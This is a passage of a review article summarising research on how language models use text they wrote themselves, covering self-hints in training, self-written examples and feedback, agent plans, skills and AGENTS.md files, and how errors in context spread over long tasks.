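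Without help, these models would probably gain even less from the same procedure, because they would also have to decide which answers to retry and would change some right answers to wrong ones. That doesn't rule out other ways of correcting errors, and it doesn't extend to large models, since the paper limits its conclusions to small ones.

### Hints that the model uses only in training

Small models can write useful hints when they see more than the final answer. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such hints in a training method called SAGE. In this kind of training, a model tries each maths problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The standard algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem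 if every attempt fails.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts includes both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 8%. A hint that raises the success rate to 20% increases that chance to 83%. The chance is highest when the success rate is 50%, so a hint that gives too much away is also bad for learning.

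SAGE first lets the model try without a hint. If every attempt fails, the model gets a slight hint, then a medium one, then a detailed one, until an attempt succeeds. The model being trained writes these "self-hints" in its own words, but the information in them comes from a complete reference solution. Its prompt contains that solution and the question, but not its failed attempts. The instructions forbid revealing the final answer, though a detailed hint can come close. For a problem about divisibility in different number bases, the detailed hint in the paper does the conversion and nearly all the algebra.

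After training, the model answers without hints. On six maths benchmarks, models trained with SAGE did slightly better on average than models trained the same way without hints.

| Model | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

SAGE achieved the extra gain but took 2.3 times as long to train Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama, the share of training problems that the model never solved fell from 40.2% to 30.0%, but some of that drop must be due to the extra attempts that come with each new hint.

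The model's own hints also worked slightly better than those of GPT-5, a much stronger model. On a set of very hard training problems, Qwen3-4B reached 58.3% with medium hints that it rewrote as it improved, and 56.5% with medium hints from GPT-5. At the other two hint levels, the lead was only 0.8 points. Liao and colleagues attribute the lead to a better match with the model's current ability, since a hint of the right strength early in training is too strong later.

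Bad hints do little damage in SAGE. A misleading hint mostly produces failed attempts, which the marking program catches, and the finished model works without hints. Comparing SAGE with the 4.4-point result also suggests that the small models there struggled to work out how to reach the right answer, even though they already had it, whereas SAGE gives the model all the steps. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

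### Self-written examples

A model can also write itself a similar problem with its solution. Before counting the ways to put five balls in three boxes, it might count the ways to put four balls in two boxes. *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using such an example. In one, the model writes the example and answers the real question in the same reply. In the other, it writes the example in an earlier call, and a new prompt supplies the example with the real question.

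They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two Llama 3 models, and asked for answers without written reasoning. On both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, all five models did best when they created the example and answered in the same reply. The table shows GPT-4o's results on MATH, including two controls.

| What GPT-4o had before it answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No example | 33.3% |
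| An example from an earlier call | 32.6% |
| The examples from the last row, moved to a new prompt | 33.7% |
| An example from an earlier call, which it first copied out | 35.9% |
| An example it created in the same reply | 37.9% |

A model's answer depends on the text so far, whoever wrote it. If someone placed the same example in the same position of the model's reply, after the same instructions, the model would continue as if it had written the example itself. So Gwak and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit comes from the process of creating the examples, and not from the examples themselves, can't be literally right.

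The rows differ in the wording of the instructions and in where the example appears, either in the user's prompt or in the model's own reply just before the answer. Although the model invents nothing when it copies an example, copying closed about two thirds of the gap between an example from an earlier call and one created on the spot, for both GPT-4o and Gemini.

Some of the benefit also came from extra computation, as with filler text. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 33.8% when it wrote 50 random letters instead of an example, and to 35.2% when it created a real example on the spot without explaining it. The content mattered more, as accuracy reached 41.6% when the example came from an earlier call and included the model's explanation of why it had created it.

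Much of this may matter only for models that aren't allowed to reason in writing. When GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash reasoned step by step, creating an example in the same reply raised their MATH scores by only 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. The study included no reasoning models.

Self-written examples can work almost as well when they are wrong. In *SELF-EXPLAIN*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write explanations for five solved questions, then used these as examples for other questions. On one set of medical exam questions, accuracy was 56.6% when the model had explained correct answers, 56.0% when it had explained wrong ones, and 53.1% when people had written the explanations. The difference between explaining correct and wrong answers was equally small on two other question sets.

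Wrong candidate answers, by contrast, did a lot of harm in the experiments with text-davinci-003. This is probably because a candidate answer directly suggests what to say, while an example about another question mainly shows the model what kind of reasoning to write.

### Checking whether a hint passes on a wrong answer

A hint that doesn't state an answer may still steer the reader towards the one its writer had in mind. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) offers a good test for this, though the model being tested doesn't write its own hints. A separate, smaller model with 4 billion parameters writes them from an image and a multiple-choice question. One such hint is "check whether they wear uniforms".

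The test used only questions that the hint writer got wrong, and compared how often the larger model chose the writer's wrong option with and without the hint. If hints passed on the writer's answer, the larger model should choose that option more often with the hint. It didn't in any of the 12 combinations of three models and four question sets. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the writer's wrong option 26% of the time with the hint and 28% without it.

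This writer was trained on hints that had corrected real errors. GPT-5 saw the correct answers when it drafted those hints. The trained writer raised the three models' accuracy on A-OKVQA by 3.8 to 7.7 points, while the same small model without the training changed it by −0.2 to +1.3 points.

Two more of their controls would suit experiments on self-hinting. In one, they gave the larger model a hint written for a different image, and the gain disappeared, so the content of the hint mattered. In the other, they asked the question again without a hint, and between 6% and 16% of the wrong answers became right.

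That second control suggests that retrying alone could account for much of the 4.4-point gain in *More Yap Less Meaning*. If a model got 60% of the questions right and a plain second try fixed 10% of its errors, retrying only the wrong answers would gain 4 points without any hint. The 10% comes from other models and another kind of question, so the figure for the small models could be quite different.

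The wrong-answer test needs to change to work for self-hinting, because the hint's writer and reader already make the same mistake. An experimenter would have to compare how often the model repeats its first mistake after reading its own hint with how often it does so in a fresh attempt.

### Feedback on a model's own answer

Feedback is a hint about an attempt that the model can still see. *More Yap Less Meaning* cites several papers expressing doubt that models could reliably find their own mistakes, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023). Other work from 2023 reported gains from feedback, but some methods, such as Reflexion, based the feedback on signals from outside the model.

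Whether feedback pays depends on how many errors it repairs and how many right answers it spoils. If a model starts with accuracy B, and feedback repairs a share R of its errors and spoils a share H of its right answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − B)R − BH

This is similar to the break-even share of good hints. A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine right answers for every wrong one, so its repair rate must be more than nine times its spoiling rate for revision to help. The required ratio rises with starting accuracy, so a more accurate model must be more selective about which answers it changes.

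Hou and colleagues report newer figures for unaided self-correction, which they used as a baseline. Each model answered a question about an image, criticised its own response and could then change its answer. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for the 1,145 test questions in A-OKVQA.

| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
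| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 80 | −0.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70 | 15 | +4.8 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32 | 22 | +0.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 5 | +0.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 16 | +0.6 points |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 19 | 1 | +1.6 points |
| Nova Pro | 41 | 34 | +0.6 points |

If a second look were only another random draw, a model would spoil about as many answers as it corrected. The results for six of the eight models are consistent with that, but those for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning are not. Grok changed few answers, but it corrected 19 and spoiled one. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least that favourable would be about one in 50,000.

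Larger question sets make smaller effects detectable. On 5,000 questions from Visual7W, another set about photographs, self-correction raised accuracy by 2.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 3.6 for GPT-5 Nano. Inkling-Small, an open model from 2026, gained 4.7 points on A-OKVQA and 3.9 on Visual7W. The 2023 conclusion therefore no longer holds in general, although the gains vary widely between models.

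These results may not carry over to maths or logic, where a model has only the question and its own working to go back to. A model that answers a question about a photograph can look at the photograph again and may notice something it missed. Reasoning models may also gain less from a separate round of feedback, since they can check their work before giving their first answer. Grok's result shows that at least one reasoning model could still find some of its errors afterwards, but none of the models in the table is a current frontier model.

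Feedback from a stronger model can help a model much more than its own feedback. GPT-5 Nano's score on A-OKVQA rose from 84.4% to 89.4% with criticism from GPT-5 Mini, but only to 85.2% with its own. But GPT-5.2 gained only 0.3 points from criticism by GPT-5.2 Pro, which is much closer to it in ability.

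## Plans and instruction files written before the task

A hint is about one question, but agents on longer tasks also write plans for whole tasks and instruction files for later sessions. A skill is an instruction file for one type of job, which may come with scripts and templates. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for calling it.

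Plans, instruction files and skills reach the model in different ways. A plan stays in the context while the agent works, though the agent may replace it. Many code projects have an instruction file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main folder, and the agent software puts the whole file into the model's input. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a one-line description, and opens the file if the description fits the task. A mistake in the skill's instructions, unlike one in AGENTS.md, therefore has no effect until an agent opens the file.

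### Plans for a single task

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, compared agents with no plan, their own plans, or plans written by people. Their main test was Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft where the player gathers resources, makes tools and eventually collects diamonds. They first tested Llama-3.3-70B without human plans, and it did best when it made a new plan every few moves, rather than before every move or not at all. Planning before every move made it less consistent, because each new plan could divert it from the last one.

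They describe the benefit of a new plan as

A = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)]

where V is the reward the agent can expect from context c onwards, and E is the average over the plans it might write. Replanning pays when A is larger than its cost in tokens, time and instability. They model the instability cost as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning therefore does little harm if the plans are good. The formula is only a way of thinking about the trade-off, since they didn't measure Q or k.

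A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then learned to decide when to plan, first by imitating games played by the 70B model and then from the game's rewards. It needed less practice than a model trained in the same way without plans, and reached difficult goals more consistently. With plans written by people, it got further than with its own and could finish the game by collecting diamonds. But it couldn't make good use of human plans until it had also trained with rewards.

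Larger models also seem to benefit from their own plans. *DeliveryBench* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simulated delivery job, with and without an explicit plan. With a plan, GPT-5's score for on-time delivery rose from 0.25 to 0.32 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.41. Time efficiency rose much more, from 0.45 to 0.94 for GPT-5 and from 0.58 to 0.92 for Claude. But the agents without a plan had to output an action directly, so some of the gain may come from writing out any reasoning before acting, rather than from planning specifically.

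Plans given to an agent from outside can help or harm. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs by GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Agents fixed more bugs with this plan than without one, and reminders of the plan every five steps helped further. Without a plan, they fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete. A poor plan was worse than no plan. Even sensible extra steps could lower the success rate if they clashed with how the model normally worked.

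An agent can also follow a plan without getting better results. In *The Default Trap* (2026), agents handled retail and airline tasks using plans that specified what to look up first. The plans changed the agents' first choice by 82 to 100 percentage points, but their success rate by only −6.7 to +5.1 points. None of the changes in success rate was clearly different from zero. The first lookup is only one of many decisions in these tasks.

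In other cases the plan may be good but the agent carries it out badly. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had models choose one of four types of plan, then handed the task to software built to carry out that type. This raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on real software bugs, compared with an ordinary agent that planned and then acted step by step. Researchers who judge self-written plans only by final success can therefore mistake poor execution for poor planning.

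### Skills that agents write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 automatically graded tasks. The tasks came with skills that people had prepared and reviewed. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

Some gains came from a single piece of specialist knowledge. One task was to identify flood risks from river data, and its skill specified the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods. With the skill, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Ordinary tasks would probably gain less than the average, because the reviewers rejected tasks that agents could easily solve without guidance. Even among the selected tasks, the curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13, sometimes because they prescribed a more complicated method than the task needed.

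Li, Chen and colleagues tested self-written skills in two sessions. In the first, an agent saw the task and a general guide to writing skills, and had to write reusable skills without solving the task. In the second, a fresh agent tried the task with those skills available, but without the first agent's reasoning. All three combinations they tested did worse with the self-written skills than with no skills.

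| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses are 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. A few runs with self-written skills are missing, but even if all of them had succeeded, the losses would shrink by only 1.1 points for Claude and GPT-5.5 and 3.1 points for Gemini.

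Li, Chen and colleagues looked for the causes by examining runs from tasks where the results differed most between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the self-written skills, so they couldn't have affected the answer.

In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. The skill-writing session and the task-solving session ran within the same trial. On one task, a 3D model conversion, the first agent produced a correct file and checked it, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial then ended while the agent was still writing the skill. Claude had solved this task without skills and with curated ones.

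In other runs, the agent read a skill and followed its mistakes. One task asked for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script that converted them. Both agents that used the skill ran the script without question and gave a mass off by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept answers that assumed millimetres, so the task may have been ambiguous. A skill for measuring vital signs by radar is a clearer case. It left out a cross-check that the curated version included, and its script did not reject implausible results.

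Only the last of these causes involves an error in the text that carried over into the answer. The clearest success for self-written skills is also misleading, because the skill was closer to an answer key than to reusable guidance. The task was to fix a website's layout, and the first agent had access to the site that the tests would check, so it wrote a skill that named the exact components to repair.

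The audit doesn't fully explain the losses, because a skill that no agent opens can't help or do harm. The Codex and Gemini agents wrote their skills beforehand, so the writing took no effort away from the second session. If only two runs in twelve had read the skills, those runs would have had to lose about 68 points to produce Codex's average loss of 11.3 points, but its pass rate without skills was only 46.8%. Either agents opened the skills much more often in the runs outside the audit, or something else differed between the two conditions. The results show that this way of writing and using skills failed, but not how much of the loss was due to wrong content.

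The first version of the paper reported a much smaller average loss, 1.3 points across five combinations. Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points from its own guidance, while GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. In that version, the agent wrote the guidance and then solved the task in the same run, so it already had the text in its context. Both the procedure and the models changed in the current version, so its larger losses don't show that newer models write worse skills.

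### Instruction files for code projects

Agents can't overlook AGENTS.md in the same way, because the software loads it for them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help with software tasks. The four agents tested were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent inspected the code and wrote its own file, following its maker's recommended procedure.

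On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from popular Python projects, average success was 0.5 points lower with the files. On 138 new tasks from less popular projects, it was about 2 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). The files significantly raised costs, by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

Developers of the less popular projects had written instruction files of their own, which allowed a direct comparison on the 138 new tasks.

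| Model | No file | Self-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

The developers' files did better than the self-written ones by about four points on average (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons of success rates, and a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below 0.0125. The developers' files also weren't significantly better than no file.

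Agents generally followed the instructions in the files, so a failure to follow them doesn't explain the lack of improvement. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. The files also led agents to run more tests and read more code, which helps explain the extra cost. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

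Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the self-written files mostly repeated what the agents could already read elsewhere in the project. They deleted all the other documentation after the agents had written their files, then reran the tests without Claude Code. The self-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So the text was useful when it held information that was no longer easy to find, and its earlier failure doesn't mean it was wrong.

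Files from stronger models didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder used files written by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but fell by 3% on the new tasks.

### Better results for model-written skills

Two other benchmarks had more favourable results. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) introduced AFTER, a set of 382 workplace tasks for jobs such as data scientist and project manager. For each of 22 skills, they compared a handcrafted version with one written by a language model. They tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4.

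The paper reports detailed results for the four jobs where skills made the most difference, covering 52 combinations of model and job. The model-written skills did better than the handcrafted ones in 37 combinations, worse in 13 and equally well in 2. Compared with no skill, they did better in 40, worse in 10 and equally well in 2. The gains were often large for small models. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, solved 15.3% of the tasks for generative AI engineers without a skill and 29.5% with a model-written one.

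The reported average gain across all the jobs was smaller, at 2.8 points. Even that figure is inflated, because it uses whichever version of the skills did better for each model. All 13 models also used the same model-written skills, so most of them weren't working from text they had written themselves. A weak model may have gained from the knowledge of the model that wrote the skills.

The models also received the skills differently than in SkillsBench. Belikova and colleagues put the right skill in the prompt and gave the model a single call, with no tools and no second attempt. The model could not overlook the skill, and writing it used none of the resources available for the task. The model also could not make up for a missing skill by exploring files or testing its work. This is similar to the AGENTS.md experiment without documentation, where self-written files also helped.

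*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn skills from experience. The benchmark has 180 tasks in 30 families, and tasks in the same family involve a similar procedure. While an agent worked on three tasks from a family, a separate model call could write or revise skills based on a record of each attempt and the test results. The skills then stayed fixed while the agent tried three harder tasks from the same family.

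The study covered ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills written before any attempt lowered average success on the harder tasks by 2.56 points compared with no skills. Skills written after the first attempt and revised only when a later attempt failed lowered it by the same amount. Updating the skills after every attempt raised average success by 0.44 points, or four more successes in 900 attempts.

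Lei and colleagues also gave agents curated skills written by people, which were useful but deliberately incomplete. Without revision, these skills lowered success by an average of 2.44 points, almost as much as the skills written before any attempt. When a self-written skill lowers success, the cause may therefore be incomplete or badly matched guidance rather than who wrote it.

### Whether feedback from real attempts explains the difference

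In SkillsBench and the AGENTS.md study, agents could inspect the task or the code before writing their instructions, but they had no test results from earlier attempts to show which advice worked. A natural explanation for the poor results is that agents need such feedback to write good instructions.

The other two benchmarks don't support this as the whole explanation. The model-written skills in AFTER's first experiment were also written without feedback from attempts, but they usually helped. In SkillEvolBench, feedback made no difference on average when the agent revised its skills only after failures. Revising after every attempt did three points better, or 27 more successes in 900, but some of that may be chance. It also changed two things at once, since the agent revised more often and learned from successes as well as failures.

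Feedback may still help in some cases. Belikova and colleagues had Codex revise the handcrafted skills once, using records of how models had performed with them. This raised success by 3.7 to 6.7 points. Their system also tests each revised skill on separate tasks and adopts it only if it improves the score by a set margin, which should screen out revisions that sound plausible but don't work. They didn't have Codex revise the skills without the records for comparison, so part of the gain may come from having a strong model rewrite the text.

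How well a skill works on new tasks also depends on the range of experience behind it. In another experiment, five systems revised skills for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, using either a narrow or a diverse set of records. On new tasks, revisions based on narrow records lowered the average share of tests passed by 0.2 points, while those based on diverse records raised it by 4.9. One system gained 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lost 2.7 on new ones. Skills can also fit one job too closely. A skill for handling PDF files improved results by 6.2 or 11.7 points in the job it came from, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another.

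SkillEvolBench shows the same problem. When skills were revised only after failures, Opus 4.6 scored 10 points higher on the original tasks than it did without skills, but 5.6 points lower on the harder ones. The feedback helped it fix particular mistakes but did not give it a procedure that worked on other tasks.

Agents may also lose useful information when they turn experience into instructions. Lei and colleagues gave agents condensed records of their earlier attempts instead of skills distilled from them. Average success on the harder tasks was 37.6% with the records, compared with about 35% with skills updated after every attempt and slightly less with no skills. The records kept details such as commands, file contents and test output, which came from outside the model. A skill keeps only what its writer selects from those details. When the writer had to save more scripts and reference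 files with the skills, agents did 1.1 points worse on average than agents with no skills.

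## How errors in the context spread to later answers

The attempt records that helped agents on SkillEvolBench described failures as well as successes. A model can learn from old mistakes, but it can also repeat them or build on them, and a long task gives it many chances to do so.

A language model can fail at a long task even if its error rate is low and constant, because a long enough task will almost certainly contain an error. Its error rate may also rise during the task, because its earlier errors are in the context and affect what it writes next. These two causes of failure are easy to confuse, but only the rising error rate is a problem with self-generated context, since a model that never read its own output could still make errors at a constant rate.

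### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes H steps without an error with probability p^H. To find the length at which this probability has fallen to s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

p^H = s, so H · ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), a model with p = 0.99 can manage 69 steps, and a model with p = 0.999 can manage 693. The two models score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. For a 90% chance of success, the model with p = 0.99 can manage only about 10 steps.

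*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can matter far more than they appear to in short tests. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to reach a more pessimistic conclusion, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Both arguments assume that steps are independent and that the model never corrects itself. If it repaired half of its errors in time, H would double from 69 to 138. In some settings, though, repairs are rare. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost behaviour that had worked, and later turns rarely restored it. A constant loss of 7–17% per turn would produce the same totals, so they don't show that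 the losses accelerated.

The error rate may also rise with the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its own earlier text. Even a slow rise changes the result a lot. Suppose the error rate grows by 0.01 percentage points per step. A model that starts at 99% accuracy now has an even chance of completing 54 steps instead of 69. A model that starts at 99.9% drops from 693 steps to about 108, so most of its advantage is gone.

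Earlier errors can't shorten these horizons, because H counts only the steps before the first error. Errors affect the steps that follow, which matters most in tasks that can still succeed after one error.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested that influence with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model gets a word, adds its number to a running total, and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. A reply counts as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make every later reply wrong.

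The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers separately, but found it much harder to keep a total while looking up numbers. Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

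A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the context grows longer or because it contains errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors, an effect called self-conditioning.

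Larger models performed better over long histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this decline comes from the otherwise useful ability to learn a task from examples in the context. Larger models are better at this, and a history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples.

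An earlier study of code showed signs of the same effect. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that CodeGen models were 7 to 200 times as likely to make a given type of error if the code above already contained an error of that type. But people had written that code, and some files may be prone to certain errors whether or not one has already appeared. The edited histories avoid this problem because the experimenters chose where the errors went.

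The edited histories don't show how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary runs, since a good model would rarely get half of its own replies wrong. A simple model gives an idea. Suppose the error rate is e with a clean history and rises by c times the share of earlier replies that were wrong. The share of wrong replies x then settles where

x = e + cx, so x = e / (1 − c)

With e = 1% and c = 0.5, the error rate eventually doubles to 2%. With c = 0.9, it rises slowly towards 10%. Self-conditioning can therefore multiply an error rate without making it grow indefinitely, and a model that rarely errs at first has few errors to condition on.

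Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated failures from more realistic agent tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find an alternative.

### Why reasoning models resisted

When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to answer correctly instead of continuing the pattern in the context, or that it may help that the software deletes their old reasoning after each turn, so they think about each new turn afresh.

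Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, also did much better without extra training when it saw only the most recent turns. But a shorter history also removes the harm from length, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to reduced self-conditioning. Dropping older turns works here because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. It would cause problems for an agent that needs to remember which files it has changed.

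Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't protect the Gemma models from earlier errors, but this doesn't show whether reasoning models resist such errors because of their special training or because their old reasoning is removed from the history. The Gemma models lacked that training, and their old reasoning had to stay in the history because they stopped reasoning without it. A better test would leave a reasoning model's old reasoning in its history, including any errors. If the model still resisted the errors, its training would explain why.

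Asking a model to check its earlier totals didn't reliably fix the problem. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning models can also do many steps within a single turn, with their earlier working still in view. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. By the formula for H, these lengths imply about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude. The results show how reliable the models had become by 2025, but the models made too few errors to show whether earlier errors lead to more.

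### Carrying a wrong value forward and copying a wrong answer

In the running-sum task, a model can't simply repeat an old reply, because the right total usually changes. Many errors spread more directly.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a list of records and number each one. The model numbered them perfectly for 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's past output. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later. When each message included a reminder of the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

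Under the running-sum task's scoring rule, a model that keeps counting from a wrong number makes no further errors, but whether the numbering is still useful depends on what the user needs. The reminder worked because it came from outside the model, and the same model showed no sign of detecting the problem without it. The count also failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before every step, even though no numbers were altered.

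*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied how models answer a question again after seeing a wrong answer to it. The wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, repeated up to ten times, with no sign that it was wrong. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37% on average. In tests on three small open models, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one wrong reply and by 24–62% after five.

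Most of the new errors repeated the wrong option the model had already seen. After ten repeats, between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers from seven small models matched that option on hard science questions with four options. A model choosing randomly among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. The option shown was also chosen at random, so the models had no special leaning towards it beforehand.

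The models' answers also became more uniform. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, from 0 bits if a model always gives the same answer to 2 bits if it gives all four answers equally often. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy fell from 0.58 bits to 0.02 after five wrong replies. Correct replies had a similar effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw one working program five times, all 50 of its attempts were identical on three of five coding problems. For two of those three problems, it had previously written 13 and 27 different programs.

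In a test by Nam and colleagues, confidence in the right answer seems to have protected models very little from wrong replies in their context. They asked 50 science questions 50 times each and compared how often a model was right at first with how often it was right after seeing wrong replies. The correlation was low, and it generally weakened with more repeats. Some of that weakening is to be expected, because once a model copies almost everything, its accuracy hardly varies from question to question. The test measured initial accuracy rather than stated confidence, but a model that gives the right answer nearly every time is confident in a practical sense.

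### Past replies in real conversations

The experiments described so far planted errors. Huang and colleagues instead used 350 real conversations with chatbots to find out how much the assistant's past replies help. Four models (Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.2 and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1) answered each user message with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one based on the full history.

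| History the model saw | Comparable quality | Comparable focus on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard for "comparable" was loose, allowing a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the margins of error. Even so, one-sentence summaries of past replies preserved most of their value and often led to better answers than the full text. They also made the answers about 25% shorter, because models that saw their full replies tended to repeat them. The summaries and the last-exchange condition both did better than the user's messages alone, so some record of what the assistant wrote is useful.

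In the main test, the past replies came from the original chatbots, not the models that were answering. When Huang and colleagues gave the models their own past replies instead, omitting those replies often made little difference to the quality of the answers.

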